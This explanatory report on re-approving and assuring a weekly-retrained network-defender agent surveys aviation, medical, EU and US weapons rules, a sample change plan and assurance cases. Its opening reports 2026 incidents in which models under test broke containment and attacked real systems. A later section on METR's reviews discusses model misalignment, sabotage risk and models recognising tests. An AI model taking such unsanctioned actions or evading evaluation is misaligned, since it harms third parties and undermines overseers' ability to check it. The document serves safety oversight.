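These cases show that a model told it is offline may still attack real systems, and that a single controlled exit can fail. They also show how the controls failed, so other organisations can look for the same mistakes.

These incidents can't show how often such failures happen. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found six harmful ones, or 1 in about 23,500. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and counted seven, or 1 in 69 million. The UK AI Security Institute, in figures that Willison quotes, found 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts, or about one for every six attempts. All three counts may be correct. Anthropic counted successful break-ins, and its larger search included a lot of work unrelated to hacking. The institute also counted failed attempts, and it used just two challenges, with internet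 access provided. A company can't use any of these figures as the failure rate for its own defender agent.

The cases are also not independent. The testing company Irregular was involved in the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and in a second incident at OpenAI, so part of what looks like an industry-wide pattern may be one supplier's mistakes appearing several times.

Whether an incident becomes public depends heavily on who looks for it and who decides to publish. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Google had known about its case since July but judged that it did not warrant disclosure, because the model had stopped and done no harm. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for disclosure obligations covering tests of advanced models. In aviation, by comparison, formal reporting systems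 collect near misses as well as accidents, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes, so investigators can study patterns that a handful of published disasters would not reveal.

By mid-2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It is a good source of scenarios for testers, but readers can't calculate an incident rate from it without knowing how many agents were in use and how many cases went unreported.

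A company's own incident log has the same bias. Suppose the defender agent wrongly shuts down ten healthy machines in a year and misses ten intrusions. Staff complain about nine of the shutdowns, but the company discovers only two of the intrusions. The log then shows nine failures on R3 and two on R2, and a manager who relies on it may make the agent more cautious about shutting machines down when it already misses too many intrusions.

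The 2026 cases are failures to contain models during tests, not failures of defender agents in service. The tests used reduced safeguards and explicit instructions to attack something. The closest case to a defender failure is the security company's automatic scanner, which installed Mythos 5's package to examine it and leaked the company's credentials. The repository's own automatic defences removed the same package within about an hour. The lack of published failures by defender agents is only mildly reassuring, because companies have little reason to announce failures such as an agent shutting down the wrong server.

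### Australia's guidance on test environments

In November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published advice on testing agents like these, *Securing AI testing environments*. The advice applies to tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and to tests with reduced safeguards. The directorate asks organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, to limit permissions, and to issue short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. It says staff should rehearse the emergency shutdown and use the lessons of each incident to improve later tests. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and Anthropic's experiment with reminders supports this warning.

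If the company with forty machines uses a language-model attacker on its cyber range, it should try to reach the office network and the internet from inside the range before each series of runs. Anthropic believes that checking such connections would have exposed its own problem sooner. The range's login server should also have a different name and password from the real one, in case the attacker gets out.

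Rehearsing a shutdown helps only if staff also know when to order one. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked the alarm to the right test but let the test continue. A company could set a rule for this in advance, such as stopping the test whenever the attacker contacts an address outside the range.

The guidance explicitly excludes production environments where agents operate. For those, the agency refers readers to the six-agency guidance.

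### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update for Falcon, which monitors customers' machines for attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. No attacker was involved. Falcon's behaviour could change after release through two separate channels, although it was not a reinforcement-learning agent.

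One channel carried new versions of the sensor, the program on each machine. The sensor includes a driver that runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. New versions went through Microsoft's driver certification, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other channel carried "rapid response content", data files that specified which behaviour the sensor should look for. Because these files contained no new driver code, they reached customers without a new certification. They were also released without a staged rollout, even to customers who had chosen to run an older sensor.

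CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis of August 2024 traces the crash to a mismatch between the sensor's code and its detection rules. A sensor version released that February introduced a type of rule with 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. This caused no harm while the rules accepted anything in the 21st field, as they did in CrowdStrike's tests and in the first four rules it released. A new rule on 19 July required a particular value there. The sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and because it was running in the kernel, Windows crashed with it. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the update because the checker was also written for 21 values. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand.

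The fault had been in certified code for about five months before new data triggered it. By the formula for a process with n successes, four good releases would have justified only a 5 in 6 expectation that the next would work. The weekly update of the company's defender agent similarly changes what the program does by changing a data file, the weights, while the surrounding program stays the same. If the company renews its approval only when the program changes, no weekly update will prompt a review.

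CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch, added checks to the sensor and the validator, and began releasing content in stages. It also gave customers more control over when they receive new content. In 2025, Microsoft began requiring security companies in its Windows partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results. It has also been developing a way for security products to run outside the kernel, where a similar fault should crash only the product.

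Staged release works very well against crashes, because they are obvious within minutes. If CrowdStrike had stopped after sending the file to 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release should also help with R3, since people soon complain when an agent shuts down their computers for no reason.

Piloting each version helps much less with R2. If the maker of the defender agent tries each version on 100 customers for a week, and each customer has two real intrusions a year, the pilot group will have about four intrusions. Reaching the 299 cases without a failure needed to claim a failure rate below 1% would take about 7,800 pilot customers in a week, and they would have to notice every intrusion.

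## Rules for re-approving a system that has changed

Anyone who approves a changing system has to decide which changes require re-approval. CrowdStrike's faulty update needed no new certification because it was a data file, and the certification rule covered driver code. Aviation regulators approve one fixed version at a time, while the US medical regulator can approve future changes in advance. The EU's product security law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and the US military retests weapons whose behaviour has changed. Of these rules, probably only the EU law would apply to an agent that defends an office network, but a company could borrow from all of them.

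### Aviation: approve one fixed version

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays the same in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing while in use. The developer of a learned AI may collect data in flight and train a better version on the ground, but has to show that each new version is safe. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version of a learning AI, so the safety evidence would have to cover the learning process itself. The agency treats this as a research topic and says new rules may be necessary, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

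By this definition, the defender agent for forty machines is learned AI even though it changes every week, because its maker retrains it elsewhere and installs the finished weights. The FAA's approach would allow these weekly updates if the maker provided safety evidence for each one. The agency acknowledges that this limits how often a maker can update, and its roadmap doesn't specify how much evidence a small revision needs. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 25 days on one cyber range, so if each update needed that test, the maker could install about one a month.

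A language-model agent that saves notes after each incident would count as learning AI, even if nobody changed its weights. Its first new note would make it different from the version that testers approved. To keep the agent fixed, the company could make its memory read-only, collect the proposed notes, and test each batch as an update.

The March 2024 issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on AI covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. It excludes reinforcement learning and systems that act without a person's full oversight. EASA also said it would initially accept no machine learning in the most safety-critical components. A defender agent trained by reinforcement learning and acting alone would fall outside this guidance even if its weights were frozen.

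EASA (2026) has since widened its scope with a proposed third issue, released in June 2026, that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. It had already proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, which EASA describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments on that proposal closed in March 2026, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. A drone blog post, 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, lists online learning (learning during operation) among the November proposal's exclusions. If that is right, EASA is moving faster to cover autonomous systems than systems that learn in service.

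A frozen model can still behave differently if the hardware or software around it changes. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that under EASA's guidance, any change to the platform that runs the model calls for an impact analysis, which determines which parts of the safety evidence the manufacturer has to renew. The company should copy this rule, because a new version of its logging software could count alerts differently and so give the unchanged model different inputs.

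Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, also describe a disagreement about a planned international standard. The FAA is concerned that the standard concentrates on how developers build a model, and wants evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. The FAA's approach would cost much more for a system updated weekly, because the maker could reuse an approved development process but would have to produce new evidence about each finished model. It is safer, though, because a good process can still produce a bad version.

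So far, regulators have mainly worked with modest systems. The FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that Collins deliberately chose a low-criticality function, in which the pilot always makes the decision. A defender agent has much more power over its computer network than this altitude tool has over an aircraft.

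Aviation rules also address changes in a system's surroundings. The FAA expects developers to plan for the full range of operating conditions over a product's life, and to handle departures from that range through the safety programme for aircraft in service. Such planning is harder for cyber systems. Engineers can describe most of the weather and terrain an aircraft will meet, but nobody can list the techniques attackers will invent in the next five years. If the agent is frozen, its test results still apply to the version in service, but they don't cover new attacks.

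### Medicine: approve the changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers agree planned changes with it in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), the FDA authorises the plan together with the original device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new marketing application. These can include significant changes that would otherwise need separate authorisation, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

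The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current version of the final guidance, which first appeared in December 2024. Such guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes. The FDA's power to approve these plans comes from a law Congress passed in 2022.

Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises what the manufacturer has to provide:

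- a description of the planned changes
- the method for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact, including benefits and risks

In the plan's method, the manufacturer has to specify in advance what data it will use, how it will retrain the model and what results a new version must achieve. Under the plan, the manufacturer cannot release a version that misses those targets.

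The FDA illustrated the idea in a 2019 discussion paper with hypothetical software for an intensive care unit. The software reads a patient's heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals, and raises an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If the new version achieves this, the manufacturer can release it under the plan. In a second scenario, the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes in advance. This could help patients, but the plan does not include it, so the manufacturer would need a new review.

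The company could treat its agent the same way. A plan might allow retraining that reduces wrong shutdowns (R3) as long as the agent still contains most intrusions (R2). If the agent started isolating machines it expected attackers to target next, the company would need to review that ability separately, even if it worked well in tests.

According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance generally requires a manufacturer to make a new submission for a significant change that the plan does not describe, or if it departs from the agreed method. The manufacturer generally needs one to change the plan as well. Otherwise, it could relax a limit whenever a new version failed to meet it.

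Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements. If a system continues to learn after release, however, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The Act therefore allows some learning in service, which the FAA still treats as a research topic.

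What it means to determine a change in advance is less clear. A provider can't know which weights next month's data will produce, but it can specify the training procedure, the tests and the permitted range of performance. Article 43(4) will work much like an FDA plan if authorities accept that specification, but few learning systems will qualify if they expect a description of the new behaviour itself.

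The two sets of rules also differ in who examines the plan. FDA staff review it before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, providers assess most kinds of high-risk system themselves, so the provider may be the only one who has judged whether its limits are strict enough.

The company's agent would probably not count as high-risk. The Act classes safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law) excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The company could still use Article 43(4) as a model for its own rules.

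### The Cyber Resilience Act and substantial modifications

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products with digital elements. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and most other obligations will apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. They assess a product before sale and again after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that affects compliance with its essential product requirements or alters the product's intended purpose.

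Many manufacturers can carry out this assessment themselves. Intrusion detection and prevention systems need an outside assessor, and a defender agent would probably belong to that group. But the weekly retraining might never trigger a new assessment, because it leaves the agent's purpose unchanged. Under the recitals, security updates that reduce risk without changing the purpose also do not count as substantial modifications.

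The Act's requirements mainly concern whether attackers can compromise the product, and they barely cover whether a defender agent makes good decisions. The Act does require manufacturers to minimise a product's negative effect on services provided by other devices and networks. A lawyer could argue that an update violates this requirement if it makes the agent shut down more healthy machines. The manufacturer would then have to test R3 after each retraining just to find out whether it needed a new assessment.

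*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that improvements in attackers' tools can also make an approval meaningless, even if the product stays the same. For example, a camera with an undiscovered flaw might pass its assessment because it has no *known* exploitable vulnerabilities. A week later, somebody might use an AI agent to find the flaw, at around $100 per attempt. The camera would then be easy to break into, but it would not be reassessed because the manufacturer had not modified it.

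He thinks the Act can cope with many newly found flaws because it lets manufacturers deal with the riskiest ones first, but that it fails when attackers can use a flaw before the manufacturer has time to fix it. He cites data showing that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 in 2021 and zero in 2025. He therefore wants periodic reassessment, an official and regularly updated description of what attackers can do, and new assessments after major changes in the threat.

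The data include only flaws that somebody exploited, which Mayoral-Vilches puts at under 1% of all published flaws, so they do not show that all certificates quickly become worthless. He acknowledges that most of the fall came before capable AI hacking agents existed. His check against a European database adds little evidence, because 1,628 of its 1,632 records also appear in the US catalogue of exploited flaws.

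A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose a product has 50 published flaws during its support period, and attackers exploit 1% of them. Of the exploited flaws, 54% are exploited on or before the day of disclosure, according to the same data. The expected number of flaws exploited this early is

50 × 0.01 × 0.54 = 0.27

If the cases are independent, about one product in four would have at least one, which is a serious risk. Popular products would probably do worse than average, and cheaper AI attacks could raise the 1%.

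Mayoral-Vilches proposes keeping a defender agent running on the product and certifying that this defence is always active. In tests on a humanoid robot, an AI attacker achieved 79% of its objectives without the defence and 14% with it. On a robotic lawn mower, its success rate fell from 75% to 8%. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes the defence he tested. The defence also includes a firewall and other conventional protection, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agent contributed. He concedes that the agent is itself open to attack and would need its own assurance. A certificate based on it would therefore depend on solving the verification problem that the product's manufacturer already has.

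The Act's text also supports a reading more favourable to the law, because the first assessment is only one of the manufacturer's duties. Throughout the support period, the manufacturer must update its risk assessment as appropriate, test the product regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Under Article 13, a manufacturer with reason to believe that a product no longer conforms must correct, withdraw or recall it. Article 57 lets authorities demand action even on a compliant product if it presents a significant cybersecurity risk and threatens certain public interests.

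On this reading, the initial assessment was never a guarantee that a product would remain secure for years, and new duties can arise as attackers improve, even without a new certificate. Mayoral-Vilches therefore goes too far in claiming that the Act cannot account for attackers' growing abilities. He is right that a buyer can't tell from an old certificate how secure a product is today. Continuing duties also help only if the manufacturer notices a problem and fixes it in time.

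### Weapons: test again after learning

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets policy for autonomy in weapons. If a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the department must test it again to check that its safety features still work and it still operates as intended. This rule is broader than the Cyber Resilience Act's because it applies whether or not the change counts as substantial. But the directive does not specify how many tests are enough after a small change.

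The directive also requires senior officials to conduct a new review of a modified version of an approved weapon if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the original. An approval therefore partly depends on what the opponent is likely to do, which is a useful idea for cyber defence. However, the rule applies only when somebody modifies the weapon, so it would not require a new review if only the enemy changed.

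None of this applies directly to a cyber agent, because the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. This is a large gap for a policy on autonomy, and the department's 2025 guidebook doesn't fill it. Other military rules still apply to cyber operations, however.

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The US is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and a 2011 US Air Force instruction required legal reviews of cyber capabilities. A military agent that damages enemy networks might count as a weapon, but an agent that defends an office network does not.

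Article 36 does not mention learning. In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross advised states to review a weapon again after a modification that alters its function. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, similarly distinguishes significant changes from minor ones. Neither approach would require a new legal review every time an agent adjusts its weights.

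Lawyers should review a weapon again if learning changes its likely effects. If an attack agent finds a faster route to the same military server, its effects may be much the same, and the earlier legal review may still hold. If it learns to spread through a hospital's network on the way, the expected harm to civilians has changed, and it needs a new review even though no engineer has edited the code.

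Lawyers can't review a new route in time if the agent learns it during an operation. A state could instead review a fixed range of behaviour, such as a list of permitted networks and actions, and use a guard to enforce it. The agent could then learn within that range, and the state would conduct another review before extending it. This would work much like a pre-agreed change plan, provided the guard could reliably identify which network the agent was entering.

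### The same four changes under each rule

The differences are easiest to see if each rule is applied to the company's agent by analogy:

| Change | Aviation | FDA-style plan | Cyber Resilience Act | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker installs retrained weights | New safety evidence for this version | No new approval if the plan covers it and the tests succeed | Probably no new assessment | Test again |
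| Agent saves notes and acts on them | No established route yet | Allowed only if the plan covers it | Unclear | Test again if its operating state changes |
| Agent gains the power to disable accounts | New safety evidence | New approval unless the plan includes it | Possibly a substantial modification | Test again, and possibly a new senior review |
| Attackers invent a technique, agent stays the same | In-service safety programme deals with it | Ordinary monitoring, outside the plan | No new assessment, but continuing duties | No automatic retest |

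The FDA's approach is the most practical for a company that wants weekly updates. Its main weakness, shown in the last row, is that approving changes to the agent in advance doesn't help when the attackers change.

### A change plan for the forty machines

The company and the agent's maker could agree on the following plan. The numbers are illustrative, and an independent tester should approve them.

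| Part of the plan | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Allowed changes | New weights from weekly retraining on the company's records and a permanent archive of past intrusions. The number of alerts needed for a shutdown may move by at most 20% in total from its approved value. |
| Changes that need new approval | New actions or access, a different model design or reward, memory or tools that the agent writes itself, and any change to the guard, the tests or the plan |
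| Tests for R2 | 30 staged intrusions that the maker has not seen. The agent may fail to contain at most two within 30 minutes. |
| Tests for R3 | Ten two-hour runs with simulated users and no intruder. The agent may wrongly shut down at most one machine in total. |
| Limits in service | The guard enforces R1 and allows at most six machines out of service at once. For its first day, the new version only makes recommendations while the old one acts. |
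| Rollback | Staff can restore the previous version within 15 minutes and use the guard's log to reconnect machines. |
| Expiry | The approval ends after 12 months, or earlier if the network grows beyond 50 machines or a newly discovered kind of attack defeats the current version in a test. |

The company should also run one attack a day without a defender, to check that the attacks work. That makes about 44 runs, which take 88 hours on one range. With the day of recommendations, a version that arrives on Monday morning can take over late on Friday.

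The plan contains no weekly test of R1 because the guard checks every relevant action, whatever the agent's weights are. The company only has to confirm that the guard is unchanged and its list of machines is correct. In a September paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) similarly says that some AI tools may not need qualification if an organisation fully and independently verifies their output.

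The R2 test allows two failures because a stricter one would reject too many good versions. A good version that fails to contain 3.5% of intrusions, for example, has only a 34% chance of getting through 30 runs without a failure, but a 91% chance of having at most two. Even with two failures allowed, the company would reject four or five good updates a year. A version that fails in 20% of intrusions has a 4% chance of being accepted, and one that fails in 10% has a 41% chance. The test therefore catches serious deterioration but often misses moderate deterioration. These figures assume that the 30 runs use genuinely different attacks.

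The R3 test has a similar weakness. A version that wrongly shuts down one machine a day on average has about an 80% chance of passing. Staff complaints should reveal the problem within days, and the guard limits the harm until then. The company would need longer tests if its machines controlled something more important than office work.

The 20% limit applies to the total change because many small changes can add up. If the plan allowed a 5% increase every week, the number of alerts needed for a shutdown could grow more than twelvefold in a year (1.05⁵² ≈ 12.6). An agent that originally acted after ten alerts might then wait for over 120, even though every update had stayed within its limit. So testers should compare each version with the one they originally approved as well as with last week's.

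### Where an adaptive attacker breaks the medical model

Much of the medical approach suits the company. The intensive care software and the defender agent both must balance false alarms against missed emergencies. For both, the maker can set targets before retraining, keep test data away from the developers, and record which data produced each version. An outside reviewer can check the plan once instead of examining every update.

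A hospital, however, often finds out later whether a patient became unstable. It can then compare the software's alarms with what happened and correct the next version. The company can't do this for intrusions that nobody notices, so it can't tell from its service records whether an update kept R2 intact.

Attackers adapt to the agent, so the 30 staged intrusions used to test it may represent this year's attacks reasonably well and next year's very poorly. Patients also change as populations age and treatments improve, but their illnesses don't adapt to the alarm software.

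The company should therefore add important new techniques to the tests as soon as it can reproduce them, and run them against the version already in service. If that version fails, the company should stop it from shutting down machines by itself until the maker has improved it. Mayoral-Vilches wants EU law to include reassessment after the threat changes, and this would do the same on a small scale. Somebody still has to decide which techniques are important enough to add, and could reasonably start with warnings from national cyber agencies.

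Publishing the plan for changes is riskier for the company than for a medical manufacturer. Doctors benefit from knowing what may change in a device and how the manufacturer will test it. An intruder who knew the company's plan could design an attack that stays just below the alert threshold, or create harmless alerts to push the weekly retraining towards the 20% limit. The independent tester needs to see the staged attacks and exact limits, but the company should keep them from the public and most of its own staff.

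An intruder who knows a weakness in last month's version could exploit the rollback by causing a series of false alarms so that the company reinstalls that version. Security engineers call this a downgrade attack. The company can reduce the risk by testing the fallback version against every newly added technique and having a person confirm each rollback. If the fallback fails those tests, the agent should only make recommendations.

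Finally, a new attack may spread faster than the plan allows the company to respond. Waiting almost five days to install the maker's fix could be worse than accepting a less thoroughly tested version. The plan could include an emergency route with ten staged intrusions, which take 20 hours. Even if the new version passes all ten, its failure rate could be as high as 26%, so the company should limit its powers until the remaining tests are finished, for example by letting it isolate at most three staff computers at once.

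## Assurance cases that are updated with the system

The company with forty machines could by now have a proof about its guard, test results from a cyber range, a drift alarm, a log of complaints and a change plan. An assurance case combines such material into one written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, as consisting of objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the arguments hold.

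For R3, the claim is that the agent rarely shuts down a healthy machine. The argument is that it did so at most once in ten test runs with simulated users who behave like the staff. The evidence is the logs of those runs. The argument also depends on assumptions, such as that the simulated users do resemble the staff and that the logging software counts alerts the same way on the range and in the office. If either assumption is false, the logs no longer support the claim, even though they are still accurate.

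An assurance case written once, before release, would describe an outdated version of the company's agent after a week. Some engineers therefore want to update the case as the agent changes. They link each piece of evidence to the version it came from and the assumptions it depends on, so that when the agent changes or an alarm goes off, they can see which claims need to be demonstrated again.

### A framework demonstrated on a nuclear inspection robot

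*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework with three phases. Before release, engineers prove what they can about a model of the system and link each result to a claim. They label the claims that depend on operating conditions, and note which monitor tracks those conditions and how much effort it would take to produce the evidence again.

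In service, a monitor that detects a violated assumption reopens the claim linked to it. Another kind of monitor tracks a confidence score for a claim and reopens it if the score falls below a limit, such as 0.95. After an update, or if an alarm persists, the engineers work through these steps:

1. Collect the changes, monitor logs, incident reports and reopened claims.
2. Sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.
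3. Rank the invalid and uncertain ones by cost and importance for safety, and choose a proof, a simulation or a manual review for each.
4. Produce the new evidence, link it to the claim and raise the version number.
5. Restore or adjust the monitors' limits.

In the demonstration scenario, a ground robot visits four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one limit and stops it when radiation passes a higher one. The team proved that this controller, a model with 209 states, never gets stuck and always reacts the same way to the same events. They used another tool, PRISM, to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that the robot finishes its round without entering a forbidden zone. The robot's assurance case is much easier to write than a defender agent's because stopping is a safe fallback for the robot.

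The team also built a plugin that reruns PRISM and rewrites part of the case whenever somebody saves the list of properties to check. Engineers still have to link the other tool's results and add the labels by hand. As the paper describes it, a change to the robot's model alone would not start the plugin. The company would need a plugin that runs when the model changes, because its agent changes every week while its requirements stay the same.

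Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the first phase, leaving the runtime monitors, the handling of updates and any learning components to future work. Their demonstration shows that software can keep an argument consistent with its proofs, but not yet that it would reopen the right claims after a learning system changes.

### Methods spread over five research fields

This gap is typical of the wider research. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classifies 262 papers published between 2019 and March 2026 on validating systems that act over many steps. The methods come from software testing, agent evaluation, the validation of software-controlled machines, runtime assurance and regulation. It finds that these fields each cover part of the problem but "rarely yield a single assurance framework".

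Only 14 of the papers were mainly about whether a validation result stays valid over time, compared with 105 about agents' behaviour. Of those 105, 97 contributed a benchmark and none contributed an assurance case. Eight of the 14 contributed an assurance case, and the reviewers found those eight only through IEEE Xplore, an engineering database. People who measure language-model agents and those who write assurance cases therefore seem to publish largely in different places.

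The zero partly reflects how the reviewers counted. They assigned each paper to one main subject, so they may have counted an assurance case about behaviour as a paper on regulation. One person selected all the papers, and the counts measure how much researchers have published, not how well the methods work. The company could still combine methods from several fields itself, but it would have few worked examples to copy.

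### Certificates for a maximum level of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that an outside body would issue for an agent. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The company's defender would be at level 4, because it acts alone but needs approval for certain shutdowns. At level 5, staff could only watch it and use an emergency off-switch.

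To get a certificate, the maker would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent stays at or below a given level. The outside body would run its own private tests. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and the maker would have to renew it when any of these changed. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates, but they don't define "minor". The company retrains the model every week, so it would need 52 renewals a year. The size of the change in the weights would be a poor guide to which of these updates are minor.

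Renewal would be much easier if the guard, rather than the agent's learned behavior, enforced the approval requirement. But a valid certificate, like the guard, would help with R1 and hardly at all with R2 or R3.

The proposed test for autonomy also has a weakness. The agent starts alone and gets more help until it reaches a target success rate, and its level depends on how much help it needed. This measures whether the agent can work without people, but a certificate for a maximum level has to show that it can't bypass them. A very capable agent could get level 5 in this test even if its maker had designed it to ask for approval.

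Feng and colleagues also raise the problem of users who approve requests without reading them. If the company's staff did this, the agent would in practice be working at level 5, even though nobody had changed the software. The assurance case should therefore list as an assumption that staff review requests carefully before approving them. The company could partly check this by recording how long staff take over each request, since someone who approves a server shutdown in two seconds has probably not examined the alerts.

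### One weekly update, claim by claim

On Monday morning, the maker of the company's agent delivers new weights. The guard, the list of possible actions and the office network stay the same. The table shows which evidence still stands after this update and after three other changes:

| Evidence | New weights | Login service moves | New backup software | New attack technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
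| R1: proof of the guard's code | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| R1: check of the guard's list of machines | Stands | Renew | Stands | Stands |
| R2: 30 staged intrusions | Renew | Renew | Renew | Renew |
| R2: comparison of the range with the office network | Stands | Renew | Renew | Stands |
| R2: review of whether the staged attacks are up to date | Stands | Stands | Stands | Renew |
| R3: ten runs with simulated users | Renew | Renew | Renew | Stands |
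| R3: comparison of simulated users with staff | Stands | Stands | Renew | Stands |

The proof for R1 still holds after all four changes because it covers only the guard's code. After the update, the company can check that this code is unchanged by comparing the guard's files with the approved copies. If the agent were a language model that could write its own commands, the company should also retest whether it can bypass the guard, because a new version might be able to do so in a way the old one did not.

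R2 is the requirement most affected by changes, since every change in the table means repeating the staged intrusions. After an ordinary update, the company repeats the 88 hours of range tests in its change plan. It doesn't need to repeat the two comparisons or the review of the attacks, which saves people's time.

Last week's test results can support a claim about the new version only if the company also claims in the case that the update probably did no harm. That claim is hard to justify when the system is retrained every week. Without a written case, people could easily rely on it without noticing.

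The old version stays in use while the new one is tested, so the company needs a separate copy of the assurance case for each. Suppose staff install new backup software on Wednesday morning. The new version's first two days of tests no longer count, and the old version's results for R2 and R3 no longer apply to the office. Retesting both versions would take 168 hours, or a full week on one range.

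The company will probably test only the new version and let the old one make recommendations without acting on them. Even then, the tests will end early on Sunday. After a day of recommendations, the new version can take over early on Monday, a few hours before the next version arrives. A second change in the same week would force the company to skip the version.

If nobody records the new backup software, a drift alarm might reveal that the number of alerts has changed. Somebody would then have to find the cause before they could tell which claims to reopen. No monitor can detect that attackers have invented something new and kept it secret, so the company needs an expiry date for the claim that the staged attacks are up to date. It could review the attacks every month and whenever a national cyber agency issues a relevant warning.

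### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what can happen when outsiders examine an argument of this kind, although they concern general-purpose models and catastrophic harm, not defender agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had in mid-July. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, consists of eight main claims and a list of limitations.

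Anthropic claims, among other things, that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. It supports this claim with four sub-claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training it actually used, and its alignment tests. In each sub-claim, Anthropic calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

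Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each of the four arguments would miss a severe problem 20% of the time. All four would miss it only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴) if they failed independently, but 20% of the time if a shared weakness made them fail together. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine more than one of the four.

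In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on METR's behalf that the risk was probably low, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their main reason was the models' still limited abilities rather than the effectiveness of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report's evidence fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the same methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

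This disagreement affects when the claim has to be demonstrated again. If the conclusion rests on the model's limited abilities, it has to be demonstrated again for every more capable model, even if the safeguards stay the same. The company could make a similar mistake with R3. If the guard's blocking of the agent's worst requests is the main reason few healthy machines go down, R3 has to be demonstrated again when the guard is relaxed, even though the weights haven't changed.

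The October review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes. The review appeared 97 days after the date the report covers. The company's agent would have gone through 13 updates in that time, so an outside reviewer working at this pace could examine the case's structure and renewal rules, but not each new version.

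METR had found similar weaknesses before. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It agreed partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is useful evidence about that model, but a new model would start without it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low catastrophic risk from models automating research and development.

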